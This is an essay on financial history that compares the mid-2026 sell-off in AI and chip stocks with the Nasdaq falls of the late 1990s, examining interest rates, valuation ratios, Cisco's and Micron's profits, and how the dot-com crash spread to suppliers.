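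The Los Angeles Times' *Nasdaq in Nose Dive as New Wave of Selling Hits Net Stocks* also put the 1998 fall at 30%. The fall looks much smaller in monthly figures. StatMuse's month-end prices show a loss of 21% between June and August, and DQYDJ's *NASDAQ Drawdown History*, which uses monthly averages and includes dividends, gives 16.7%. The Nasdaq-100's 11% fall in 2026 comes from daily closing prices, so it should be compared with the 30% figure.

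CICC's list also omits a fall in the summer of 1999. The Nasdaq Composite dropped 11.3% between 16 July and 4 August, according to the Los Angeles Times, and slipped a little further the following week. It was back at a record by 10 September, according to the Star-Bulletin's *Dow off 1.58; Nasdaq at record* (1999). Liu and Hao may have left this fall out because it lasted less than four weeks, while the falls they listed lasted between 70 and 94 days. But SOX fell from its June record to its July low in 37 days, which is closer to the length of the omitted fall than to those on the list.

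They also count only two falls of more than 10% between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and the summer of 2026, one in early 2025 and one in early 2026. There was at least one more, in August 2024, which *The Nasdaq falls into a correction* (Goepfert, 2024) described at the time.

A more serious weakness is that a list of falls before a boom's final peak can include only those that ended in a recovery, because otherwise the peak would have come earlier. The four recoveries show that a boom can survive falls of this size, but not how often it does. Goepfert's count is more useful for that. The Nasdaq had gone through 33 corrections since 1971, and about a third of them had turned into bear markets. On that record alone, a correction is more likely than not to stop short of a bear market.

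The strength of shares outside technology, which reassured some investors in July, has been a rare and inconsistent signal during Nasdaq corrections. Schaeffer's Investment Research (2021) looked at 25 earlier Nasdaq corrections and found only two in which the Dow Jones Industrial Average had risen. The Nasdaq gained almost 50% in the year after the first, in early 1997, but lost almost 60% after the second, at the height of the technology boom.

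### When falling prices damage the business

The commentator Xu Liang discusses the same four falls in *互联网泡沫前，纳指四次大跌都涨回来了*, an essay published on the Chinese business website Huxiu on 7 August 2026. Xu argues that the Nasdaq recovered from those falls, but not from the one that began in March 2000, because the first four did not stop customers from buying equipment. In 2000, falling share prices made it hard for internet companies to raise money, so they ordered less, their suppliers' profits dropped, and share prices fell again.

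This is a better way to use history than matching percentages, because it explains how falls of 15% and 78% could start in the same way. Xu saw July 2026 as a mixture of the first, second and fourth falls. As in 1996, investors feared that chipmakers' profits were at the top of a cycle, and SK Hynix's shares fell even though its quarterly profit was about seven times as high as a year earlier. As in 1997, they began to distinguish between companies that could profit from AI and those that were only spending on it. As in 1998, worries from outside the industry, including rising bond yields and geopolitical conflict, made investors quicker to sell the shares they had crowded into. Xu found no damage to the financial system like that of 1998, and Situational Awareness's collapse a week earlier does not contradict him, because its lenders got their money back.

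Xu named five signs that would change his mind:

1. Several cloud companies cut their spending on data centres for at least two quarters in a row and blame weak AI revenue or idle capacity.
2. The price of renting AI chips and the share of them in use both fall, even though people are using more AI.
3. Chip and server makers report cancelled orders, growing stocks of unsold goods and slower payment, all at once.
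4. Companies that depend on outside money to buy chips default or stop expanding.
5. Lower share prices lead to lay-offs and spending cuts that reduce demand further.

None of the hyperscalers had cut its spending by the end of July, so judged by the first sign, Xu was right that there was no crash yet. But this sign comes late. *Imagine* (2026), published on the economics blog Econbrowser in early July, showed that American share prices peaked at the end of the first quarter of 2000, while business investment peaked in the fourth. By the end of that year, the Nasdaq Composite had fallen 51% from its high. An investor who also waited for two quarters of cuts would have kept their shares until the middle of 2001.

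The second and fourth signs could appear sooner, because chip rents and borrowing costs change every day. There was already some strain in July, when the yearly cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default had reached about 2.1% of the amount insured, up from less than 0.4% two years earlier, according to the daily market letter *I've Got My Eye on* (Dauber, 2026). That cost was still far below the level that would suggest a likely default, and Oracle had borrowed more heavily for AI than most of the large cloud companies.

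### 1996, 1997, 1998 or 1999

Well before the sell-off, Wall Street was arguing about which year 2026 resembled. *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain* (Lichtenberg, 18 May 2026) described the two main camps. Julian Emanuel of the investment bank Evercore ISI said the rally since March felt like 1999, because relatives, doctors and Uber drivers were all talking about AI shares. Dan Niles, a fund manager and former chip analyst, compared 2026 to 1997. He thought the industry was in the third or fourth year of building its infrastructure, with more growth ahead.

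Jeff Buchbinder of the brokerage LPL Financial supported the earlier date with figures. The Nasdaq-100 had gained about 140% since ChatGPT's release, compared with 1,090% between Netscape's debut and March 2000. Technology shares cost about 25 times forecast profits, compared with 58 times at the peak. The 1,090% fits a count from the release of Netscape's web browser in December 1994. Counting from Netscape's first sale of shares eight months later would give a much smaller gain.

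Goldman Sachs strategists led by Ben Snider called the S&P 500 "one big trade" because technology had produced 85% of its return so far that year. They noted that shares had done poorly after similarly steep rallies in mid-1998, late 1999 and late 2021. But Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at the bank, found that the gains were spread much more widely than in 1999 and 2000.

On 9 June, Richmond (2026) reported in *Hedge Fund Investor Says Today's AI Boom Is 'Nothing'* that the hedge fund manager Gavin Baker had called the AI boom "a gentle sine wave" compared with 1999. Violent daily swings in chip shares in July made that description harder to defend. On 4 August, Citi (2026) also rejected the parallel with 1999, arguing that companies were paying for most of the construction themselves rather than borrowing.

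Much of the disagreement comes from what each person chose to compare. The table lines up mid-2026 with the 1990s in six ways.

| Measure | Mid-2026 | Closest point in the 1990s boom |
|---|---|---|
| Time since ChatGPT or Netscape's browser came out | Almost 43 months at SOX's peak | July 1998 |
| Gain in the Nasdaq-100 since then | About 140% in May | 1997 |
| CAPE of the S&P 500 | 36.5 | First half of 1998 |
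| Variation in monthly returns between shares | 15.6% in May | Around the turn of 2000 |
| Analysts' forecasts of long-term profit growth | 20.2% a year | None, since the 2000 peak was 18.6% |
| Federal Reserve policy | On hold, with investors expecting a rise | Early 1997 or spring 1999 |

The timing is strikingly similar, because the Nasdaq Composite also peaked in July 1998 before losing 30%. But the similarity depends on when the internet boom is taken to have started. If it started with Netscape's initial public offering, July 2026 corresponds to March 1999 instead. There is also no reason why two booms should last equally long.

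The measures that give an early date mostly describe how far prices had risen, while those that give a late date describe how investors and analysts were behaving. Both can be accurate, because prices had not reached the extremes of 2000 but people were already forecasting and trading much as they had then. The choice of date matters a great deal to an investor, because the Nasdaq Composite more than tripled from mid-1997 to its peak but gained only 24% from the end of 1999 to that peak.

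In Goldman's comparison of fast rallies, the shares that had recently risen most followed the path of their 1999 counterparts almost exactly for two months, according to Dauber, then fell at the point where the 1999 shares had kept rising. This could mean that 2026 was not like 1999, or it could be a dip before the rest of the rally.

### What rate cuts did for the Nasdaq

Many people credit the 1998 recovery to the Federal Reserve, which cut its policy rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight, three times that autumn. The Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations* lists cuts of a quarter of a percentage point each on 29 September, 15 October and 17 November, which took the rate from 5.5% to 4.75%. Goldman Sachs, in a short history of the dot-com bubble, links the abundant money that followed to the Nasdaq's 86% gain in 1999.

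The Nasdaq's response to interest rates was much too irregular to support the explanation that cheap money caused its final rise. If cheap money did cause it, the main cause of that rise was absent in July 2026.

| Period | Policy rate | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 1997 | One rise, from 5.25% to 5.5% | Reached its low in April, then gained more than half in a year |
| September to November 1998 | Three cuts, from 5.5% to 4.75% | Reached its low on 8 October, set a record by December |
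| 30 June 1999 to 10 March 2000 | Four rises, from 4.75% to 5.75% | Gained 88% |
| January to December 2001 | Eleven cuts, from 6.5% to 1.75% | Lost 57% between the first cut and October 2002 |

Liu and Hao do not mention the Fed's rate rise of March 1997, although it came in the middle of the second fall they discuss. The market recovered anyway, and the Fed left its rate at 5.5% for the next eighteen months. It also held rates steady throughout the third fall and recovery.

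In 1996 shares stopped falling in July, before interest rates began to help. Investors expected the Fed to raise its rate in September, but the Fed left it unchanged, and the ten-year yield fell from 7.0% to 6.0% by December.

Most of the Nasdaq's final rise took place while the Fed was raising rates. By 16 November 1999 the Fed had reversed all three of its 1998 cuts, yet the index rose by another half in less than four months. The ten-year Treasury yield also climbed, from about 4.2% in October 1998 to almost 6.8% in January 2000.

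At the end of 2000 the Deseret News (2000) blamed the threat of inflation and higher interest rates for the sell-off in technology shares. Rates may well have contributed, and the Fed raised them twice more after the peak, to 6.5% in May. But they had been rising for more than eight months before the index turned, so they do little to explain why it peaked when it did.

Rate cuts did not stop the Nasdaq's fall in 2001. The Fed unexpectedly cut rates by half a point on 3 January, and the index rose 14% that day, its largest one-day gain ever. It went on to lose more than half its value because internet companies had run out of money and were ordering less equipment. A cut can restart lending when a credit market has seized up, as in 1998, but it doesn't make companies buy equipment they don't need.

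The cuts may also have worked by convincing investors that the Fed would step in whenever markets were in trouble. Traders called this the "Greenspan put", after the put option, which protects its owner against falling prices. Investors could keep believing this even when rates later rose, so it fits the events of 1999 better than low interest rates do. The effect is hard to test, because nobody recorded how much of each share's price depended on that belief.

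### Interest rates in the summer of 2026

In early July 2026, Econbrowser suggested that shares in the largest technology companies might recover "with lower policy rates", but investors were expecting rates to rise. The Fed had kept its rate between 3.5% and 3.75% since December 2025, and inflation had been above the 2% target for five years.

The Fed voted 12–0 to leave rates unchanged on 17 June, at Kevin Warsh's first meeting as chairman. It left them unchanged again on 29 July, but by nine votes to three, with Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan in favour of a quarter-point rise (Federal Reserve, 2026). Market prices implied about an 11% chance of a July rise on 15 July and roughly a 40% chance just before the meeting.

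The Fed's first rate rise in three years came on 16 September, when all twelve voters supported an increase to between 3.75% and 4%, according to Rogers (2026) in *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision*. Roytburg (2026), in *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike*, added that Fed officials expected no cuts before the end of 2027.

Long-term interest rates rose without the Fed acting first. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (29 July 2026), Warsh said that some of the increases in bond yields since the June meeting ranked in about the top tenth of the past two decades. He took a position close to the opposite of a Greenspan put, welcoming the increases as a sign that investors were reacting to the economy and not to hints from the Fed, or learning "to play the ball, not the referee".

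Dauber thought these yields explained the whole sell-off. He focused on real yields, the return a bond pays above expected inflation. On 24 July the ten-year real yield was 2.43% and the thirty-year was 2.95%, the highest since that series began in 2010. Gold and silver were falling along with chip shares, and all of them tend to lose value when safe bonds pay more. Dauber also repeated a comparison with 1999. The thirty-year real yield was only about 0.7 percentage points below the S&P 500's earnings yield, so shares offered little extra reward for their risk.

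Rising yields probably made the fall worse, but they rose too little to explain all of it. If investors raise the return they require from 10% to 10.5%, the formula Pastor and Veronesi start from implies that a share whose dividends are certain to grow by 5% a year loses 9% of its value, and one whose dividend growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8% loses 17%. SOX fell 29%. The ten-year real yield rose by only 0.12 percentage points in the week to 24 July, and SOX was already down 18% for the month before that week began.

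Real yields were at a record level partly because the data series is short. It leaves out early 2000, when ten-year inflation-linked bonds already existed and yielded more than 4%. The Fed's rate was also much lower relative to inflation in 2026 than in 1999. It was about equal to the 3.5% rise in consumer prices in the year to June 2026, whereas in June 1999 it was almost three points above inflation. The level of interest rates was therefore easier on shares in 2026 than in 1999, though rates were moving in the same direction.

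The comparison with 1998 partly holds without rate cuts. A forced seller can finish selling whatever the Fed does, so the claim that prices would rebound after Situational Awareness's sale did not depend on lower rates. Credit markets also did not need the help they had needed in 1998. On 24 July companies with weak credit paid 2.8 percentage points more than the government to borrow, well below even the 4.0 points of mid-August 1998. But investors expected a boom after LTCM's rescue in large part because of the Fed's response, and in 2026 they could expect no such response.

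Optimists had better precedents in April 1997 and August 1999, when the Nasdaq recovered while the Fed was raising rates or had just done so. The boom lasted almost three more years after the first recovery and seven months after the second.

### Greenspan's bet on productivity, and Warsh's

The Fed kept rates steady in September 1996 largely because Greenspan believed that computers were making workers more productive than the official figures showed. If wages rise 5% a year and output per hour grows 1.5%, the labour cost of each product rises about 3.5%, and companies will probably raise prices. If output per hour grows 3% instead, the labour cost rises only about 2%. A central bank that expects the faster productivity growth can let the economy keep growing without raising rates.

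Greenspan was right about productivity. Its growth rose from about 1.5% a year to more than 2.5% in the late 1990s, while inflation stayed low. Alan Blinder, his former vice chairman, was among the economists who had doubted it. Roytburg (2026), in *The man who invented the Fed’s magic trick just died*, asked Blinder about AI on 23 June, the day after SOX's record. Blinder called the valuations of some AI companies "wild", saw "some eerie parallels" and hoped it would end differently.

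Warsh admired Greenspan and hoped that AI would raise productivity as the internet had. In April, before he became chairman, the Federal Reserve (2026) described the economy without mentioning productivity, but the June statement, reproduced in investingLive's *The full statement from the June 2026 Fed rate decision* (2026), called productivity growth and capital investment "strong". The July statement repeated this.

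Warsh had much less time than Greenspan to find out whether he was right. In 1997 inflation fell from 2.8% in March to 2.2% in August, so Greenspan could wait without much risk. Warsh took over after five years of inflation above target. AI was also adding to inflation before it could reduce it, because data centres were pushing up the prices of memory and other chips. On 29 July Warsh listed this among the questions his committee had discussed, and said the timing and size of AI's effect on supply were "hard to predict".

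Greenspan had faced a version of this problem. In 1996, productivity growth was his reason to leave interest rates alone. By February 2000 he was telling Congress that the productivity boom had made shareholders so much richer that they wanted to buy more than the economy could yet produce, and he now saw it as a reason to raise rates.

A central banker can therefore believe in a new technology and still raise rates. Warsh did so in September despite President Trump's long-standing demand for lower rates, a tension reported in *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era* (Irwin, 2026). The bet is also a poor guide to share prices, since Greenspan's productivity forecast came true and people who bought the Nasdaq at its peak still lost more than three-quarters of their money.

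## Share prices and profits in 2000 and 2026

People who reject the comparison with 2000 most often argue that the leading AI companies earn real profits. The Next Web reported this argument on 3 July, in the first days of the sell-off. These companies are among the most profitable in history, and Nvidia earned more than $120 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026. The argument holds only if the profits last and investors in 2026 were paying a reasonable price for them.

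### Three ratios for one share price

Suppose a share costs $100. After adjusting for inflation, the company earned $2 a share in each of eight years, then $3, then $6 last year. Analysts expect $8 next year.

| Ratio | Profit per share used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price-earnings | $6, last year's profit | 16.7 |
| Forward price-earnings | $8, next year's forecast | 12.5 |
| CAPE | $2.50, the ten-year average | 40 |

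The forward ratio makes the share look cheap, while CAPE makes it look as expensive as the whole American market was in 2000. The forward ratio is the better guide if profits reach $8 and stay there, but if they drop back to $3, the buyer has paid 33 times the company's normal profit. Fortune (2021) warned that when profits rise to an unsustainable level, the ordinary ratio shrinks and the price looks artificially low. When profits have risen for good, CAPE makes the price look too high.

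Investors could therefore disagree in September 2026 about whether the market was expensive. Leger (2026), in *Shiller CAPE Ratio*, put CAPE at 40.3, its highest since late 1999. Yardeni (2026), in *Tech Is Top Dog Again As Investors Conclude It Is Cheap*, wrote that shares had become cheaper because analysts were raising their profit forecasts faster than prices were rising. He added that his conclusion assumed the forecasts were right.

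### The 2000 peak and the summer of 2026

Each row of the table below uses the same measure for both dates. The CAPE figures come from the data page *Shiller PE Ratio*. The ratios for the technology sector come from Jeff Buchbinder of LPL Financial, as Lichtenberg quoted them in May. The figures for the five largest technology companies come from Goldman Sachs, as the website Parameter reported them in April. Chase's *The ‘Magnificent Seven’ effect* (2026) provides the figures for the ten largest companies.

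| Measure | Around the 2000 peak | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAPE of the S&P 500 | 44.2 in December 1999 | 42.8 on 2 June |
| Technology shares, price divided by next year's forecast profit | 58 | 25 in May |
| Five largest technology companies, price divided by forecast profit two years ahead | About 52 | About 20 in April |
| Ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | About 28% | About 38% on 30 June |

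By CAPE, American shares were almost as expensive at the start of June 2026 as they had ever been. The ratio was about the same as in March 2000, when it had already slipped from its peak to about 43. Shiller's spring forecast used a figure of 36.5, similar to early 1998, but that was from before most of the year's rally. The June figure was closer to the levels of 1999.

Other readings from the summer are lower. The Next Web gave a range of 38 to 40 in early July, and the *Shiller PE Ratio* (2026) feed showed 41.4 on 12 June. Timing probably explains part of the difference, because each quarter of record profits raises the ten-year average and lowers the ratio.

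Compared with interest rates, shares look like somewhat better value in 2026 than in 2000. A CAPE of 40 means that average past profits equal 2.5% of the price, about the same as the 2.4% that ten-year inflation-linked government bonds yielded in late July. In March 2000 the figures were 2.3% for shares and more than 4% for bonds. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the difference between the two yields the excess CAPE yield, and found that it was approaching levels last seen in the dot-com bubble. Even without the 30 shares most affected by AI, it was around its lowest since 2007, so the shares that investors moved into during July were not especially cheap either.

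CAPE may also exaggerate how expensive the market is. In a May paper summarised in The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2026), Federal Reserve Board economist Dino Palazzo argues that accounting rules have caused CAPE's false alarms since the 1990s. Companies must deduct research spending from profit at once, although the research may earn money for years, and occasional large write-downs distort average profit further. Palazzo's corrected ratio predicts long-term returns much better. The correction might lower the ratio more for 2026 than for 2000, since companies that spend heavily on research now make up more of the index.

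Either way, CAPE is a poor guide to returns over the next few years. It had reached 40 by January 2026, when Shiller and Black (2026), in *Quarterly Review and Outlook*, saw some signs of a speculative bubble. On 3 August the S&P 500 was still up about 10% for the year, according to Webull (2026). Over longer periods, returns after high CAPE readings have been worse. Slides published by the Jacobs Levy Center (2018) show that when CAPE started above 26.4, shares returned an average of 0.9% a year after inflation over the next decade, and never more than 5.8%. But nearly all those decades began in 1929 or in the years around 2000, so the evidence comes mostly from two episodes. Leger's model predicts returns of 1.3% a year over 16 years, before inflation. Shiller and Black's ten-year forecast is 3.2% a year, with a 95% range from −5.9% to 12.4%, which includes both a decade of losses and a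 very good one.

Forward ratios support the optimists much more strongly. Technology shares cost less than half as much relative to forecast profits as they did in 2000. The table's figure for the five largest companies is especially low because it uses profits two years away, but Goldman's more ordinary ratio for the largest five was still only 28 in September 2025, compared with 50 in 2000, according to Fortune (2025). If profits turned out to be half what analysts forecast, the sector's true ratio in May would have been 50. But analysts were too optimistic in 2000 as well, so the true ratio then was above 58.

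By August, the largest companies' share prices had fallen further relative to the rest of the market. *Goldman: The real AI risk is an earnings bubble, not valuations* (2026) reports that shares in the five largest American companies cost only slightly more per dollar of expected profit than shares in the other 495 companies in the S&P 500. Software shares worldwide carried a premium of around 20%, compared with nearly 200% at the start of the century.

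In June, Bank of America found that the gap between the most expensive and the cheapest shares had reached extremes seen only before the crash of March 2000, according to *How the AI trade is stirring dotcom-era jitters across global markets* (Zhang, 2026). This can be true while the five giants are reasonably priced, because the most expensive shares in a market often belong to much smaller companies.

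### A more concentrated index

The S&P 500 weights companies by market value, so a fund that tracks it puts the most money into the largest companies. Ten companies make up 38% of the index, so an investor who buys such a fund for broad exposure to the American economy has more than a third of their money in those ten. According to the Bank of England, AI companies of all sizes made up about half of the index in June, twice their share in 2022.

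How concentrated the market looks in 2026 compared with 2000 depends on which companies are counted. *Market Concentration from Railroads to AI* (Thompson, 2026) compares ten large AI companies, at 39% of the index, with all technology, media and telecoms stocks in the late 1990s, at 41%. The two figures are close, but one covers ten companies and the other several whole industries. Chase makes a fairer comparison by counting the top ten companies at both dates, and finds that their share of the index was much larger in 2026.

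A company can make up a large share of the index without being overpriced if it earns a similar share of the profits. In May the top ten companies made up 41% of the index's value, by Lichtenberg's figures, and earned 34% of its profits. Investors were therefore paying about 35% more for a dollar of profit at these companies than at the other 490. That premium is modest for businesses growing much faster than the rest. Concentration matters more for how much damage a setback would do. It can also reverse quickly. Thompson notes that the top ten's share fell by roughly half within five years of the last peak.

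### Loss-makers and giants in 2000

People who reply that AI companies have real profits assume that the dot-com boom was about unprofitable companies. Many of the new companies were indeed unprofitable. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who tracks American IPOs, found that only 14% of the technology companies that went public in 1999 and 2000 were profitable. Roughly 500 companies went public in a single year before the crash, and new listings in early 2026 were a fraction of that, according to Fortune (2026). Goldman Sachs also contrasts an AI industry led by established firms with the dot-com era's many start-ups, which had little capital.

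Ritter counted only newly listed companies, and the proportion of all listed technology companies that lost money would be a better test. Even that would make 2026 look healthier than it was, because the boom's biggest loss-makers were not listed. OpenAI, which lost billions of dollars in 2025, was still private in the summer of 2026. A similar company in 1999 would probably have gone public years sooner. Investors who owned only listed shares were still exposed to OpenAI through the companies that sold it computing power or held stakes in it.

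The start-ups also accounted for only a small part of what investors lost after 2000. Hürriyet Daily News' *Should we fear an artificial intelligence bubble bust?* describes the dot-com bust as mostly wiping out smaller companies, and contrasts it with the risk in 2026 to five giants worth $18 trillion. Most of the companies that went bankrupt were indeed small, but much of the money was lost on the largest companies of March 2000, which included Microsoft, Intel, General Electric and Cisco, all of them profitable. Cisco's market value fell by more than 5,000 times the $82.5 million that Pets.com raised when it sold shares in February 2000.

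### Cisco after 2000

Cisco made the routers and switches that direct internet traffic, so its place in the dot-com boom was much like Nvidia's in the AI boom. It was briefly the most valuable company in the world in March 2000, at more than $500 billion, but was worth around $60 billion by October 2002 (Fortune, 2026). Its shares did not close above their old record until 10 December 2025 (Vlastelica and Reinicke, 2025).

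Cisco's business did well over those 25 years. The table shows profits from its annual reports alongside its share price at the two records.

| | March 2000 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | $80.06 | $80.25 |
| Yearly profit | $2.7 billion | $10.2 billion |
| Profit per share | $0.36 | $2.55 |
| Price-earnings ratio | 222 | 31 |

The profits are for the financial years that ended in July 2000 and July 2025. Profit per share grew sevenfold, or about 8% a year, partly because Cisco bought back its own shares. The ratio of price to profit fell to a seventh of its earlier level, so the share price ended up about where it had started. The forward ratio also fell, from 96.7 in late 1999 to 19 in December 2025, according to Parameter (2025).

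American consumer prices rose by about 90% in the meantime, so someone who bought in March 2000 had recovered only about half of their money in real terms, not counting the dividends Cisco began paying in 2011. The shares reached a record $119.36 in May 2026, but they needed to reach about $150 to keep up with inflation. At 30 times profits, a Cisco share would have cost about $11 in 2000. The price fell below $9 in 2002, so most of the crash only brought it back to what investors would usually pay for a good company.

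Cisco was an extreme case, but Microsoft, whose profits were far larger, took almost 17 years to regain its 1999 high, in October 2016. Both cases show that real profits don't protect investors who pay too much for shares, so profits alone don't rebut the comparison with 2000.

Investors were paying much less for each dollar of profit in 2026 than in 2000. Nvidia was the first company to reach a market value of $5 trillion, which is about 42 times its profit for the 2026 financial year. If that ratio fell to 21 and profits stayed the same, shareholders would lose half their money, far less than the 90% that Cisco's shareholders lost. A loss like Cisco's would almost certainly require Nvidia's profits to fall too.

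### An "earnings bubble"

Goldman's Peter Oppenheimer and his fellow strategists accepted that risk in a note of 3 August, writing that technology did not appear to have a valuation bubble, "but there may be an earnings bubble". They meant that prices could be reasonable relative to current profits, but that those profits were too high to last. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Wall Street's bulls are starting to admit the earnings bubble is real*, found this notable because Goldman's researchers were usually among the most optimistic on Wall Street. In April, before the steepest part of the rally, Goldman Sachs' *Are Technology Stocks Cheap Now?* (2026) had argued that technology was becoming attractive because it cost less than the global market relative to expected growth.

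Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang, two other analysts at Goldman Sachs, had set out the argument in July in *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026). They began by noting that American profit margins shrank in the late 1990s while share prices soared, whereas margins were still rising in 2026. Forward price-earnings ratios had not risen that year, because profit forecasts had kept pace with prices.

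But they also pointed out that the investment boom was producing many of the profits that justified the prices. Accounting rules strengthen this effect. Suppose a cloud company buys $100 of chips that cost the chipmaker $40 to produce. The chipmaker records a $60 profit at once, while the cloud company spreads its $100 cost over the chips' useful life. If the chips last five years, it deducts $20 a year. In the first year, the two companies' combined profit rises by $40 even if the chips have earned nothing. If the chips never earn anything, the companies lose a combined $40 over the five years, but $80 of the cloud company's cost appears after the first year.

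While spending on chips keeps growing, chipmakers record new profits faster than their customers record the costs of earlier purchases. When spending stops growing, the costs catch up. Profits during a building boom are therefore a weak test of whether the building was worthwhile, though that doesn't make them false. If the chips earn the cloud company well over $100, everyone gains.

Wilson and Chang also compared the market's gains with an estimate of the revenue AI might eventually generate. AI-related companies had added about $27 trillion of market value since November 2022, $8 trillion of it in the previous seven months. The bank's central estimate of the present value of AI's extra revenue for the owners of American companies was about $9 trillion. Some of the $27 trillion has nothing to do with AI, because companies like Amazon and Microsoft have other large businesses, and faster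 adoption of AI would raise the $9 trillion estimate. An estimate of this kind could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the added market value is three times the estimate. The most plausible way to close that gap is to assume that AI companies will keep an unusually large share of the gains from AI instead of losing them to competitors.

Profit growth in the rest of the market was much weaker. Fortune reported in April that Goldman expected AI infrastructure to provide roughly 40% of the growth in S&P 500 profits in 2026. By May, analysts had raised their forecasts for the index's 2027 profits by 8% since the start of the year, but Lichtenberg noted that forecasts excluding AI infrastructure and energy companies had hardly changed.

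Second-quarter profits were far better than expected. On 30 June analysts expected S&P 500 profits to be 23.2% higher than a year earlier. By 24 July, when 27% of companies had reported, the figure was 37.9%, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026). Chip shares fell steeply over those weeks, so current profits can't explain the fall. Investors may have been worried about later profits.

Profit growth for the quarter eventually approached 52%, but Gupta and Roberts (2026), in *U.S. earnings are exceptional. Stocks are playing catch-up*, put it at about 32% without one-time investment gains at two of the index's largest companies. For every $100 of profit a year earlier, companies now reported about $152, of which about $20 came from those gains. Such gains can come from a rise in the value of a stake in another company, so rising asset prices can increase reported profits and make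 share prices look more reasonable. Growth of 32% is still excellent, but an investor who included the gains would have underestimated the quarter's price-earnings ratio by about 13%.

### Memory chips and the trouble with low ratios

The danger of paying for temporary profits is greatest in memory chips. Makers of standard memory sell nearly the same product, so they have to accept the market price, and a new factory takes years to build. Suppose a chip costs $4 to make and sells for $10 during a shortage, a profit of $6. A 30% fall in the chip's price, to $7, would halve the profit to $3, and a 60% fall would eliminate it. A share that cost 10 times profits during the shortage would cost 20 times profits after the 30% fall, even if the share price hadn't changed.

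In late May 2018, for example, Micron's shares reached about $62, which was 5.4 times the $11.51 a share it would earn that financial year. That ratio is almost the same as Micron's forward ratio of 5.7 in July 2026. By Christmas the price had more than halved. Profit fell to $5.51 a share in the next financial year and $2.37 in the year after that, so someone who bought at $62 had paid 26 times the profit of 2020. For this reason, experienced investors in these companies often treat a very low ratio as a warning.

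Avoiding such shares permanently can also be costly. Micron was worth more than ten times as much at the end of July 2026 as at its 2018 peak, even after that month's fall.

The swing in profits before July 2026 was larger than in 2018. SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, but its quarterly profit grew about sevenfold in the year to mid-2026. If Sandisk's forward ratio stayed level while its shares rose 858%, analysts must have raised their profit forecasts almost tenfold. Morningstar's *Q3 US stock market outlook* attributed the industry's record margins to shortages that let manufacturers raise prices substantially. It expected profits at Micron and Sandisk to grow strongly in 2026 and 2027, but judged their shares well overvalued because new supply would arrive in 2028. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, was already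 short Micron by mid-July, according to Emerging Europe.

Other analysts saw the sell-off as a chance to buy. On 20 July Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley argued that memory for data centres would remain in short supply into 2027. Bank of America thought the shares could rise by two-thirds. If profit forecasts had stayed the same, a rise of that size would have taken Micron's forward ratio only from 5.7 to 9.5.

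Moore and Morningstar largely agreed about supply, since a shortage that lasts into 2027 is compatible with new factories opening in 2028. They disagreed about how much the shares would be worth once the shortage ended. By a rough calculation, Micron's share price would be justified if profit stayed at the forecast level for two years and then fell to about a quarter of it. At 5.7 times forecast annual profit, each of those two years would earn back 17.5% of the price, or 35% in total. If investors would then pay 15 times a more normal profit, that profit would have to be 4.3% of the price to cover the remaining 65%.

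Micron's price in July therefore allowed for profits to fall by about three-quarters after two good years. Between 2018 and 2020, its profit per share fell by nearly four-fifths. A repeat of that slump would have left buyers slightly worse off than the price allowed for, so the shares were neither obviously cheap nor absurdly expensive. The calculation leaves out interest. It also overstates the money available to shareholders by counting all of Micron's profits, when a memory maker has to spend much of what it earns on new factories.

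July's news about supply was hard to interpret. ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, reported a record order backlog, a sign that the industry was adding capacity quickly. SK Hynix was reportedly slowing its expansion of high-bandwidth memory, the kind that AI chips use. Slower expansion would prolong the shortage, but it might mean that the company expected less demand.

### Nvidia's profits in November

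Nvidia's chips are much harder to replace than memory chips, so it has more control over its prices than memory makers do. Part of the threat to its profits comes from its own customers. Amazon was already using its own AI chips, and on 8 July the chip designer Cerebras announced that it would develop one with OpenAI. If these chips were good enough, Nvidia would have to charge less, and its margins would fall even if demand for computing power kept growing.

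There was no sign of this by the autumn. On 17 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and a net profit of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). It kept about 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, the same as a year before. The quarter's profit was more than half that of the whole previous financial year. At that pace, a $5 trillion valuation would be about 19 times yearly profit instead of 42.

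Anyone who sold in July because they expected AI profits to fall within months was wrong about Nvidia, but its results are weaker evidence against a later fall. About 93% of its revenue came from data centres, so Nvidia still depended on the same building boom. Cisco's revenue was also about two-thirds higher than a year earlier in the quarter that ended in October 2000, seven months after its shares peaked. Two quarters later it reported a loss of $2.7 billion.

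## How the 2000 crash spread, and how AI spending is funded

Cisco's sales were still growing rapidly seven months after its shares peaked because many of its customers were spending money they had raised before the crash. When that money ran out, they stopped ordering. Whether 2026 could end the same way depends largely on who is paying for AI data centres and where they get the money.

### From the March peak to the recession

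The Nasdaq Composite peaked on 10 March 2000. Ten days later, the magazine *Barron's* estimated that at least 51 of 207 internet companies would run out of cash within a year. Internet shares fell 58% in the five weeks after the peak, losing almost $700 billion of market value, according to *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares* (Schultz, 2006). The Nasdaq as a whole fell 25% in the week to 14 April.

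A profitable company can wait for its share price to recover, but a start-up with $60 million in the bank that loses $10 million a month has six months to raise more money, find a buyer or close. Raising money soon became very hard. Venture capital funds, which invest in young private companies, put about $105 billion into American start-ups in 2000 and about $40 billion in 2001. Schultz found that internet companies sold almost no new shares that year. Pets.com announced in November 2000 that it was closing, nine months after going public.

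The start-ups had been buying advertising, servers and network capacity, so their suppliers lost sales next. Xu adds that some orders had never reflected real need, because customers had bought early or placed the same order twice. Cisco's revenue fell 30% from the quarter ending in January 2001 to the next, and it wrote off $2.25 billion of parts and equipment it no longer expected to sell.

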